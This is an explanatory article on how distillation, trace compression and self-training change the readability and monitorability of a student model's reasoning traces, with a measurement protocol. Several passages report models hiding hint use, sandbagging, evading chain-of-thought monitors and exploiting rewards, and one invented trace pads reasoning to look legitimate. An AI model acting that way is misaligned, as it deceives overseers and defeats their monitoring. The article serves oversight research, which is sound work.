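# How Distillation, Trace Compression and Self-Training Affect the Readability of a Student Model's Reasoning

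## How one model's reasoning text becomes another model's training data

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate work before it answers. This work is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and on a hard question it can run to thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Developers train other models on these traces because they contain worked steps that a bare answer lacks. Many models therefore learn to reason from text written by another model or by an earlier version of themselves, and they can pick up odd habits from it. Developers also read traces to find out what a model is doing, so it matters whether a person or a program can still follow the traces a model writes after such training.

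### How training produces long traces

Silvestri and Cetin (2026) describe the usual way to train a reasoning model in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*. Developers first fine-tune a language model on questions paired with written reasoning and correct answers, which teaches it the format. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts questions whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Reasoning traces get longer during this stage because attempts in which the model checks its arithmetic or tries another method tend to succeed more often, and a reward based only on correctness doesn't penalise the extra length. OpenAI likewise says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that its models learn through training to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

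This procedure leaves the wording of the trace largely free. For a question x, the model samples a trace r and then an answer y, and training maximises the average of a reward R(y), which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. R does not score the trace itself. The simplest version of the algorithm gives every token in an attempt the same push, upward if the attempt did better than the model's average and downward if it did worse, so a stray word gets the same push as a digit carried in an addition. If the stray word appears equally often in successes and failures, the pushes cancel over many attempts, and training neither encourages nor removes it.

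*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from many AI companies and institutes, explains why models still need the trace for long reasoning. In a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier language models, information from later layers can return to earlier layers only through tokens the model has already written. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the trace, which acts as working memory. But people may not be able to understand what the model writes there. The paper attributes the readability of current traces to a habit of using language as humans do, which models learn in pretraining on huge amounts of text. Rewarding final answers does not reinforce this habit, and the paper cites earlier research in which models trained with such rewards drifted away from legible English.

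### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

"Readable" can mean legible, faithful or monitorable, and these properties don't always occur together in practice. Legibility is how well a reader, human or model, can follow a trace. Faithfulness is how well the trace reflects what determined the model's answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor that reads the trace can detect a given property of the model's behaviour, so a monitorability figure is hard to interpret without knowing the monitor and the property. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is more monitorable than a model that omits it.

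For example, a model might be given a chemistry question with a leaked answer key that marks C, when it would have picked B without the key. It writes four sentences of chemistry that end at C and never mention the key. The trace is legible, since anyone can follow it, but it is unfaithful. It omits the key's influence on the answer, so a monitor looking for use of the key finds nothing.

Something close to this happens in real models. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) recounts a test from April 2025 in which Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. These figures probably make the traces look less faithful than they were. Exame also reports later work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed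 that a hint can influence the written steps without being mentioned. For some models, more than half of the explanations that didn't mention the hint counted as faithful by other measures.

Suppose the model meets the same leaked key and writes: "key say C. 直接 C. no calc, add steps after so look ok." The grammar is broken, and 直接 is Chinese for "directly". Although the trace is hard to read, a reader who gets through it learns exactly why the model chose C. Legibility is poor, but faithfulness and monitorability are good, at least for this one property.

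Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score legibility and coverage separately in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They grade legibility from 0 to 4, giving a 2 to traces that mix languages. Coverage measures whether the trace contains all the steps a person would need to reach the answer, so a trace in a foreign language can earn full marks for it. When they cut steps out of good traces, coverage fell, but the remaining text often stayed highly legible. This second case matters more for anyone who shortens traces, because a short trace that reads well may be missing steps the reader needs.

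### Why developers want to read traces

The main reason to keep traces readable is oversight. Korbak and colleagues point out that when models exploit a flaw in their reward or sabotage a task, their traces often show it explicitly, with phrases such as "Let's hack". Traces have also revealed goals that a model's outputs concealed, and faults in tests, such as when a model recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* adds that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The company's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra in internal use includes the model's traces, and the system pages staff who can stop a task.

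A monitor does not always catch more violations when it reads more text. Exame describes a simulation in which the UK's AI Security Institute had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra check records of another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the records with a violation when it saw only actions, and 51% when it also saw the full traces. This does suggest that a plausible trace can lead a monitor to drop a correct suspicion. The institute raises the possibility that models of one family share blind spots, but the published account gives neither the number of records nor a cause, so the result is weak evidence for a general rule.

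In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its trace and better able to control what it wrote there. It could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published on November 17, found that the new Astra is even better at evading trace monitoring in some tests, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

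The safety overview gives no cause for this decline, so we can't attribute it to distillation or shortened traces. The post *Astra is hard to monitor* reproduces a passage of the Astra card in which OpenAI defines the decline as a fall in how much incriminating information the trace contains, which is different from the text becoming garbled.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reports that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase controllability, a model's ability to shape its own trace on demand. The traces a team uses to train a student are model-generated data. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported low controllability across frontier models and called this reassuring. A model that cannot steer its trace will have trouble cleaning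 it up for a monitor. As OpenAI notes, though, controllability is an imperfect proxy for monitorability.

### One pipeline with four steps

Distillation, trace compression and self-training look like separate techniques in the literature. They are easier to compare as versions of one pipeline:

1. Generate. A model writes traces and answers for a set of questions.
2. Select. The developer keeps some of them. A common rule is the answer filter, which keeps a trace only if its final answer is correct.
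3. Edit. The developer deletes, rewrites or translates parts of the text, or leaves it alone.
4. Train. The developer fine-tunes a model on the result.

Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* describes a case, first reported in a Reuters investigation, that includes all four steps. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to translate and process them into 10,750 bilingual examples. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on these examples. OpenAI hides its models' raw traces from users, so the researchers used answers instead of full traces, but the steps are the same.

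| Route | Generate | Select | Edit | Train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | A teacher, usually a larger model | Often an answer filter | Anything from nothing to a full rewrite | A student, usually smaller |
| Trace compression | The model itself or a teacher | Often an answer filter | Deletion of tokens or steps, or a shorter rewrite | The same model or a student |
| Self-training | The model itself | Usually an answer filter | Usually nothing | The same model, often for several rounds |

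In distillation, as the term is used here, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's trace and answer token by token. Fine-tuning minimises the sum of −log p(z_t | x, z_<t) over all positions t, where x is the question, z is the trace and answer together, and p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token after the question and the text so far. Every token has equal weight in this sum, whether it is a stray word or a number. The student therefore also learns to reproduce wording that reinforcement learning did not constrain in the teacher, even though nobody decided that the wording was good.

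Korbak and colleagues list four threats to monitorability: more reinforcement learning, direct supervision of the trace, indirect pressure from grading outputs, and architectures that reason without text. They don't list training on another model's traces separately, although teaching a student to imitate a trace token by token is about as direct as supervision of a trace can get.

Demand for traces is strong enough that some people try to take them without permission. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that traces can contain information the final answer leaves out, which makes them especially valuable for training. OpenAI's automated attackers recovered protected reasoning from GPT-6 Astra in 54.0% of attempts on average, and from GPT-6.2 Astra, which has newer safeguards, in 0.2%.

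Compression differs mainly at the edit step, where a program or a model cuts the text before anyone trains on it. Some developers use no stored dataset and instead shorten traces during reinforcement learning. A simple version replaces the reward R(y) with R(y) − λ|r|, where |r| is the number of tokens in the trace and λ is the penalty per token. The trace then affects the reward, but only through its length. Korbak and colleagues warn that a penalty of this kind might lead a model to skip important reasoning steps. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) used compression as one of three ways to make test models less monitorable. An extra stage of training then improved monitorability in every case.

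In self-training, a model learns from reasoning traces it wrote itself. Each round of writing traces and training on them is a generation, and the next generation starts with any changes the training made to the model's wording.

Some methods combine these routes. In Silvestri and Cetin's method, a frozen copy of a model writes a full trace and an answer, a program cuts the trace at a random point, and a second copy learns to predict the same answer from the part that remains. The training loss covers only the answer tokens and has no term for the trace's length or style, yet the trained models wrote shorter traces even when free to write at length. A developer can therefore change how a model writes its reasoning without grading the traces. The method sometimes reduced accuracy. Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, improved from 26% to 64% on grade-school arithmetic problems with a budget of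 128 reasoning tokens, but fell from 34% to 24% on a harder mathematics set with a budget of 8,192 tokens.

### Quirks that do work and quirks that do none

A quirk is a recurring feature of traces that the task does not require, such as a switch of language, a stray word or clipped grammar. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, occasionally switches to Chinese when the user writes in another language. Each step of the pipeline may remove a quirk, copy it or make it more common.

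Severe quirks seem rare in the reasoning traces a student would learn from, at least on academic benchmarks. Emmons and colleagues had a model grade the traces of five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, on difficult questions. Average legibility scores ranged from 97% to nearly 100% of the maximum, and no trace scored below the middle of the scale. The lower scores went mostly to circular or convoluted text. Since they graded only traces that led to correct answers, their sample resembles the training data a student would get after filtering for correctness. These results are fairly encouraging for a single round of distillation, but they provide little evidence about what happens to a rare habit over several rounds.

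How a step affects a quirk depends a great deal on whether the model would reach correct answers less often without that quirk. Suppose a model writes "hmm" before it rechecks a sum, and rechecks less often when someone deletes the word. The "hmm" looks like padding but helps trigger the recheck. Another model might open every trace with "Okay so" but solve just as many problems without the phrase. The extreme case of a useful quirk is encoded reasoning, in which features of the text other than its ordinary meaning carry the reasoning steps. For example, the choice between "so" and "thus" might record an intermediate result. OpenAI says it has seen no evidence of reasoning concealed in unrelated text in GPT-6 Astra.

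Fine-tuning copies both idle and working quirks. Removing an idle "Okay so" makes the training text cleaner and loses nothing useful, but a student trained without a working "hmm" may learn the sum and not the habit of checking it. An answer filter tests only final answers, so it selects for a quirk only to the extent that the quirk occurs with correct answers.

To test whether a quirk helps the model, a developer can start with a method Korbak and colleagues propose for traces in general, which is to alter the trace and check whether the final output changes. The developer removes the quirk from a half-finished trace, lets the model continue, and compares the accuracy with that of untouched traces. A drop is not conclusive, because the model may do worse merely because the edited text is unlike its own. To check for this, the developer can replace other, harmless words in the same number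 of places and compare the drop in accuracy. The result holds only for the model tested. Switching into Chinese may help a teacher that is strong in the language but not a student that is weak in it, so the developer has to repeat the test on the student.

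## Measuring readability before and after training

To find out whether a distilled student's traces are harder to read than its teacher's, and whether training caused the difference, a developer needs to compare the teacher, the student before training and the student after training. Suppose a grader scores the teacher's traces 96 out of 100 for legibility and the student's traces 84 before training and 90 after. Training made the student's traces more legible, and they still score below the teacher's because they started lower. Without the score from before training, the developer might conclude that distillation had made the student's traces less legible.

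The comparison also needs a score that means the same thing for all three. A developer can have a strong model grade the text, or give the text to a weak model and see whether the text helps.

### Grading traces with a strong model

Emmons and colleagues score legibility and coverage with an autorater, a long prompt that turns any capable language model into a grader. They developed it at Google DeepMind and mostly ran it on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The grader reads a question and a trace and scores each property from 0 to 4.

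Under the legibility prompt, the grader imagines a typical person reading the text without outside help. A few unintelligible phrases in otherwise clear text lower the score to 3, and gibberish scores 0. Bad reasoning does not lower the score as long as a person can follow it.

The prompt includes worked examples about the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. A trace that contains only the last step, the square root of 25, gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage. A complete derivation in German, for a question in English, gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. Another example, in which the numbers appear as the shapes of clouds over a lake, gets 2 for both, partly because a reader can't be sure that the model is doing mathematics.

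Emmons and colleagues tested the autorater in two ways. They first took a good trace for one chemistry problem and damaged it by hand, either making the language more and more flowery until it became random characters, or cutting more and more of the text. They adjusted the autorater's prompt until its scores matched the ones they expected, so the agreement isn't independent evidence that it works. They then damaged a larger set of real traces automatically, encoding some as strings of letters and digits, rewriting some in an invented language, and switching languages every few words in others. Average legibility fell from nearly 100% of the maximum to between 0 and 50%, depending on the type of damage.

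This is good evidence that the autorater catches severe damage, but weaker evidence that it catches mild damage, such as one stray word per page. A student trained on mostly clean traces seems more likely to show mild damage.

Emmons and colleagues left out wrong answers because a model tends to write confused text when a question is too hard for it, and the score would then partly measure ability. But a student usually solves fewer questions than its teacher, and probably easier ones, so averaging over each model's own correct answers compares the two on different questions. A developer can avoid this by comparing them only on questions that both solved.

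Averages can also hide rare failures. If one trace in 50 is complete gibberish and the other 49 are perfect, the average readability score is still 98%. A developer should report the share of traces below a chosen score as well as the average.

Emmons and colleagues advise against using the autorater's scores as a training objective, since a model could learn to score well without becoming easier to read. Using the autorater to choose training traces creates a milder version of the same problem, so a developer who has done this would do better to evaluate the student with a different grader.

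### Testing whether a weak model can use the trace

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested how much a trace helps a weaker model, which they call transfer utility. They took a trace that led to a correct answer and gave a weak model the question and the first three sentences of the trace, as though the weak model had written them. The weak model then continued the trace and answered. They repeated this with the first six sentences, the first nine and so on, up to the whole trace, and marked every answer right or wrong.

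Traces differ in length, so they measured progress as a percentage of the trace. The main score, first-order transfer utility, is the average accuracy over the whole way through:

FOTU(T) = (1/|X|) · Σ_{x ∈ X} μ_T(x)

Here T is the model that wrote the traces, and X is the set of points 2%, 4%, 6%, ..., 100%. μ_T(x) is the weak models' accuracy when given the first x% of each of T's traces, averaged over the traces and then over the weak models. If a weak model fails until it has seen 40% of a trace and succeeds from that point on, it is right at 31 of the 50 points, so the trace scores 31/50 = 0.62. If it succeeds only from 90% onward, the score is 0.12.

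A trace can have high transfer utility and still be unpleasant to read. The clipped note "key say C" from the earlier chemistry example would give a weak model the answer almost at once. If C is correct, the note's transfer utility would be close to 1, although the autorater would mark it down. A second-order score partly guards against this by measuring how evenly the points where the weak model first succeeds are spread over the length of the traces. The score is low when a model habitually reveals the answer at the start or leaves the important step to the end.

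The study covered 84,396 traces from 12 open models on three sets of questions: competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA) and logic puzzles from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The weak models were Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, with about 1 billion. Roytburg and colleagues scored transfer only on problems that all the large models had solved, so no model was scored on an easier set.

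The ranking of the 12 models was fairly stable. The rankings produced by the two weak models had a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 means the same order, and rankings on different question sets had an average correlation of 0.81. Longer traces tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68), but a ranking with the effect of length removed still had a correlation of 0.73 with the original. The score was only weakly related to where the correct answer first appeared in a trace.

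Two of the 12 models look like a teacher and its student. DeepSeek-R1-0528 is a large reasoning model, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is a smaller Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs.

| Measure | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 70% | 68% |
| First-order transfer utility, rank of 12 | 3rd | 11th |
| First-order score on MATH | 0.549 | 0.406 |
| First-order score on LSAT | 0.526 | 0.419 |
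| First-order score on GPQA | 0.633 | 0.473 |
| Second-order transfer utility, rank of 12 | 10th | 6th |
| Shortness of traces, rank of 12 | 11th | 6th |

The distilled model was much less useful to weaker readers than R1-0528, but the study doesn't establish that distillation caused the gap. DeepSeek distilled the model from an earlier version of R1, so the table compares a student with a model that wasn't its teacher. Roytburg and colleagues also didn't score the Qwen model before distillation. The gap might come from the starting model, the change between versions of R1, or the distillation. Some of it may be due to length, because R1-0528 writes longer traces. The researchers also ran most of the other models themselves but collected R1's traces through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, because R1 was too large for their machines.

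Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether transfer utility predicts how well a weak model can check a trace for errors. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro insert mistakes into correct traces and asked the weak models which traces were wrong. On MATH, Phi-3-Mini's precision, the share of flagged traces that were wrong, rose with the transfer utility of the model that wrote the traces (a correlation of 0.90). But Llama-3.2-1B caught a smaller share of the errors in traces from models with high transfer utility. On GPQA, no relation remained after they controlled for trace length, perhaps because a small model doesn't know enough science to notice a false statement. Transfer utility is therefore a reasonable supplement to a legibility grade for mathematics, but I would not rely on it for questions that depend on factual knowledge.

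### One model, two hosting companies

How a model is run can change how legible its reasoning appears far more than most training would. A researcher who posts as Jozdien reported in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* that DeepSeek-R1 often wrote garbled traces. This surprised the blogger nostalgebraist, who had used R1 a lot and usually found its traces fluent, and who reran the experiment in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*.

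Jozdien's code gave R1 the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond, a hard subset of GPQA, without the answer choices, and collected three traces for each question. OpenAI's GPT-4o then graded the traces for illegibility, with higher scores for text that is harder to read. The code sent its requests to R1 through OpenRouter, which forwards them to companies that host open models. In the original run, every request went to Targon. The re-run used the same code and grader but sent the requests to Novita.

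| Result | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.305 | 2.280 |
| Traces scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Traces scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The garbled text almost disappeared in the Novita traces, and nostalgebraist found none that was illegible in any meaningful sense. The grader's criticisms of the worst ones concerned repetition and convoluted chemical names. The Targon traces had contained long runs of unrelated words and fragments, which nostalgebraist calls "token soup" and attributes to badly configured servers. Such servers can garble the final answer as well as the trace.

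The evidence for which company was running R1 properly comes from accuracy, since differences in legibility alone would not show it. With about 300 answers per company, the rise in correct answers could be partly luck, but the fall in incorrect answers, from 40.3% to 28.8%, is harder to explain that way. The difference was largest on questions whose Targon traces averaged 7 or more for illegibility, where 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, against 48% of Novita's. Both companies appear to have stored the model's weights at the same reduced precision of 8 bits, so precision probably doesn't explain the difference. nostalgebraist did not identify the actual fault.

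Jozdien replied that the re-run was "pretty convincing" and conceded that bad inference set-ups had contaminated the results, so the paper did not support some of its claims. He wrote that he should have tested the model's capabilities through different providers instead of trusting their labels. He still argued that illegible text might help a model more than no text at all, even if legible text would help it more. nostalgebraist agreed, and said that the re-run had tested only whether the garbled traces did better than legible ones.

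A second attempt, *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, also failed to reproduce the garbled R1 traces with the original code. It too used Novita, so it adds little evidence about other providers. It did rule out a change in the grader as the explanation, because GPT-4o gave the original traces much the same marks as before. The same code did produce illegible traces from QwQ-32B, a smaller Alibaba model, much as in Jozdien's original data, so the correction for R1 should not be extended to every model in the paper.

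In distillation studies, the teacher is often too large to run locally and the student usually is not, so a developer may well use a hosting company for the teacher and run the student in-house. If Targon had hosted R1, its traces would have looked so bad that almost any student's would have seemed more readable. If Novita had hosted it, the same student might have shown no improvement, or even a loss, and the developer could not have learned anything about the training from either result.

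### What graders get wrong

Even when models are served identically, their scores depend on the grader. When Emmons and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader, the legibility score of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B fell from 97.3% to 93.6%. They describe the two sets of scores as similar, and the five models kept the same order, but the gap between Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grew from about 2.5 points to about 6. A developer who graded the teacher with one model and the student with another could easily mistake a difference of that size for an effect of distillation.

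The disagreement can be worse with a less detailed prompt. In the post *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, several grader models scored the same QwQ traces using Jozdien's original prompt, and their scores differed significantly. The post recommends using such scores as a first filter to pick out traces for a person to read.

Graders also mark down some text that a reader could follow. In the same post, traces that switched language got worse marks even though they were mostly coherent, and so did traces in which the model was merely confused. The autorater's rules give a wholly Chinese trace for an English question 0 for legibility, however clear the Chinese is. Emmons and colleagues chose this rule deliberately because a monitor ought to notice an unexpected change of language, and they accept that it may fit translation tasks badly. The score is therefore useful for judging whether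 an English-speaking reviewer can follow the trace, but misleading as a test of whether the text has turned into nonsense. A student that picks up its teacher's habit of switching to Chinese will lose marks just as a student that writes nonsense will, so a developer should count language switches separately.

A more basic limit is that readable text may not show which steps matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of a step by running the model many times from just before the step and again from just after it. If V is the share of the first runs that reach the model's original final answer, and Q the share of the second, the importance of the step is

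A = Q − V

In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first sentence was about the problem set-up, and that step changed nothing. The second was about the coordinates of a point. The model then found a wrong sign, and its chance of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to about 94%. Someone reading the two sentences would have had little reason to think the second mattered more.

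Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. They scored the models' choices on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.02, because only about 2% of steps were important. On solutions with correct answers, models they had trained for the task scored between 0.065 and 0.10, while noise in the measurements limited even a perfect judge to roughly 0.5 to 0.6. The trained models did better on solutions with wrong answers, scoring 0.28 to 0.30. Du and colleagues suspect this is partly because the important step there is often the final answer itself, which is easy to spot.

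The experiments used small Qwen3 models on mathematics, mostly with their long reasoning mode switched off, so the numbers may not carry over to large reasoning models. A low value of A also doesn't prove that a step is unnecessary, because a capable model may be so likely to carry out a necessary calculation that seeing it written down barely changes the odds. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who judges a student by its text, since a student may have learned to write "let me check that" without learning to check, and neither a grader nor a person could tell this from the sentence.

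Testing whether the answer depends on the trace requires changing the trace and checking whether the answer changes. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) remove the trace, paraphrase it or replace it with irrelevant text. They measure how each change affects the answer's probability and compare this with the effect in the model before fine-tuning. A legibility score cannot replace tests of this kind, or tests of what a monitor can detect, so it should be reported alongside them.

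### A protocol for comparing teacher and student

The following procedure avoids most of these problems at modest cost.

1. Choose questions that are hard enough to need a trace and that are absent from the training data. Give the teacher, the untrained student and the trained student the same prompts and the same limit on length, and collect several traces per question. Count the traces that hit the limit, since a trace cut off halfway can look like a trace with missing steps.

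2. Run all three models on the same serving set-up. If the teacher is too large for this, check that its accuracy through the hosting company matches the developer's published results on the same benchmark, or compare two companies, before grading any traces.

3. Grade every trace with the same version of the same grader and the same prompt, and don't tell the grader which model wrote it. Then grade a portion again with a model from a different family. If the two graders disagree about which of the three models is more readable, the difference is too uncertain to report.

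4. Compare legibility and coverage on questions that all three models answered correctly, and give the share of low marks as well as the mean. Treat the difference between the trained and the untrained student as the effect of training, and the difference between the trained student and the teacher as the gap that remains.

5. Read some traces by hand, including all those with low marks and a random sample of the rest. A small random sample is poor at finding rare quirks. If a quirk occurs in 1% of traces, 50 random traces will miss it about 60% of the time, and 300 will still miss it about 5% of the time. For a quirk that a program can recognise, such as Chinese characters in an English trace, search the whole set.

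6. Report each model's accuracy on all the questions beside its legibility. If the trained student's traces become garbled and its accuracy falls as well, check the serving set-up before blaming the teacher's traces.

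## Training a student on unedited teacher traces

In the simplest form of distillation, a developer fine-tunes the student on every teacher trace that passes the answer filter, without editing any of them. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, write the filtered dataset D and the loss L, the quantity that training minimises, as

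D = {(x, r, ŷ) : ŷ = y}

L = −Σ_{(x, r, ŷ) ∈ D} log P(r, ŷ | x)

Here x is a question and y is its known answer, r and ŷ are the trace and answer the teacher wrote, and P is the probability the student assigns to that text. Other losses also use the probabilities the teacher assigned to words it did not write. But companies often keep those probabilities private, and the teacher and student may split text into different tokens, so most developers train only on the text the teacher wrote.

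The answer filter may barely change how common a quirk is, even when traces with the quirk are wrong more often. Suppose a quirk appears in 2% of a teacher's traces, and those traces are correct 60% of the time, compared with 70% for the others. After the filter, the quirk still appears in 1.7% of the training data.

Even traces with deliberate quirks can pass the filter, because their final answers can still be right. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes that a teacher's owner restyle its traces to make them harder to learn from. In one style, the teacher commits to a specific wrong number, retracts it and then solves the problem correctly. In another, it replaces everyday words with obscure technical ones.

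### How the loss treats a stray word

L adds up −log p for every token of the trace and answer, where p is the student's probability for that token. Take a two-line trace about a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4:

> Okay, teapot. Square the legs.
> 3² + 4² = 25

If "teapot" and "25" are one token each and the student gives each a probability of 0.1, each adds −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3 to the loss.

In practice, the stray word usually has a larger effect on training. A student that has learned some arithmetic might give "25" a probability of 0.5, which adds 0.7 to the loss, and "teapot" a probability of 0.001, which adds 6.9. Each training step raises the student's internal score for the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, so it raises the score for "teapot" about twice as much as the score for "25".

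A dataset filtered for correct answers also lacks the failed attempts that, in reinforcement learning, cancel out the reinforcement filler words get from successful ones. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, likewise argue that fine-tuning cannot teach a student to tell filler from a decisive step, because it gives both equal weight.

Students pick up their teachers' style. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that, on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, a distilled model used human-sounding expressions and logical connectors about as often as its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that the tokens whose rank among the student's choices changed most during fine-tuning were mostly stylistic, such as "wait", "But"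 and "Let".

### Why a quirk can fade

A student that learned its teacher's traces perfectly would show each quirk as often as the teacher does. Suppose "teapot" follows "Okay," in one trace out of 200, and the student initially gives it a probability of 0.001. That one trace pushes the word up by 0.999, while each of the other 199 pushes it down by only 0.001. The word becomes more likely until its probability reaches 1 in 200, where the pushes balance.

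Fine-tuning may stop well before that point. A training set of 5,000 traces would contain only 25 teapots, and a developer may train on the set just a few times. The student's earlier training also makes the word unlikely, because "teapot" almost never appears in the middle of a calculation in ordinary text. The student needs much less training to pick up a habit it already partly has, such as opening with "Okay".

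Sampling from a student at a temperature below 1 can hide a quirk it has learned. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If a stray word has a probability of 2% at temperature 1 and the only alternative has 98%, a temperature of 0.6 cuts the stray word's probability to about 0.15%. In a trace with 100 places where the word could appear, the chance of seeing it at least once falls from 87% to 14%.

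*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) uses the recommended settings for the R1 family, which combine this temperature with a top-p of 0.95. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and discards the rest, so the 2% word would never appear. The student would still assign the word some probability, so it could reappear if someone ran the model with looser settings.

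A low temperature makes a quirk more frequent when it is already the most likely choice. At a temperature of 0.6, such a quirk's probability rises from 60% to about 66%, and at 0 the model produces it every time.

### Why a quirk can grow

A student can also show a habit far more often than its teacher. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied models that get stuck repeating themselves, counting a response as looping if the same run of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. On AIME problems at temperature 0, the small student OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for its teacher, Alibaba's QwQ-32B. A perfect copy would loop no more than the teacher, so the researchers attribute the excess to errors in what the student learned.

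Part of their explanation is that the student cannot tell which step comes next. Suppose the teacher, at a certain kind of point, takes a useful step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. The useful step is one of five, depending on the problem, and the student cannot tell which one fits. It then gets the lowest loss by assigning a probability of 14% to each step and 30% to restating.

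In general, if the teacher makes the easy move with probability p and the student cannot tell n hard moves apart, the student gives the easy move probability p and each hard move (1 − p)/n. In the example, the teacher restates less than a third of the time, but at temperature 0 the student always restates, and each restatement brings it back to the same choice.

Pipis and colleagues proved this for an idealised learner and reproduced it in small models trained on a path-finding task. They also found a similar case in a real student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, which kept restating that each word was a sorted pair while working on a problem about sorting pairs of letters. When QwQ-32B continued the trace from just before the final loop, it made substantial progress. Raising the temperature removed most of the looping, but the students still wrote longer traces than the teacher.

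Each sentence in a loop can be clear, so checking sentences one at a time can miss the loop. A comparison restricted to correct answers leaves out traces that loop until they hit the length limit, because they never reach an answer. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of those to the easiest, so an easy test set will also miss much of the looping.

Hu and colleagues found that students also copy the length of a teacher's traces without learning when to write at length. The correlation between the length of a model's traces and the time people took on the same problems averaged 0.64 for R1 and 0.34 for six students distilled from it. The students matched the overall spread of R1's trace lengths, but used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as comparable models that were not distilled.

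Those comparable models had a correlation of 0.53, which suggests that distillation made the students worse. But the comparable models were instruction-tuned versions, and DeepSeek built several of its students on other versions, so the different starting points may explain some of the drop. Either way, a long trace from one of these students is a weaker sign that the problem was difficult than a long trace from R1. Surface copying might also help explain why R1-Distill-Qwen-32B ranked 11th of 12 on transfer utility, though nobody has tested this.

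### Tracing each sentence to its source

A student might write like its teacher on the training questions but revert to its earlier style on new ones. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* by having distilled models answer new questions and tracing the origin of each sentence.

They fed every response back into the teacher, the student as it was before distillation, and the distilled student. Each model gave a probability to every sentence given the text before it. To compare sentences of different lengths, they took the geometric mean of the n token probabilities:

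p = exp((1/n) · Σ_k log p_k)

They then sorted the sentences into four classes using two thresholds, α and β. If all three probabilities are within α = 0.1 of each other, the sentence is shared. Otherwise, they compare the probabilities from the teacher and the original student. If these differ by more than β (set between 0.1 and 0.2, depending on the model and test), they assign the sentence to whichever of the two gave it the higher probability. If the difference is smaller, the sentence is boosted, which usually means that distillation made an existing habit more likely. The probabilities below are invented, and the sentences are classified with β = 0.15.

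| Class | Teacher | Original student | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Teacher | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Student | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Boosted | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

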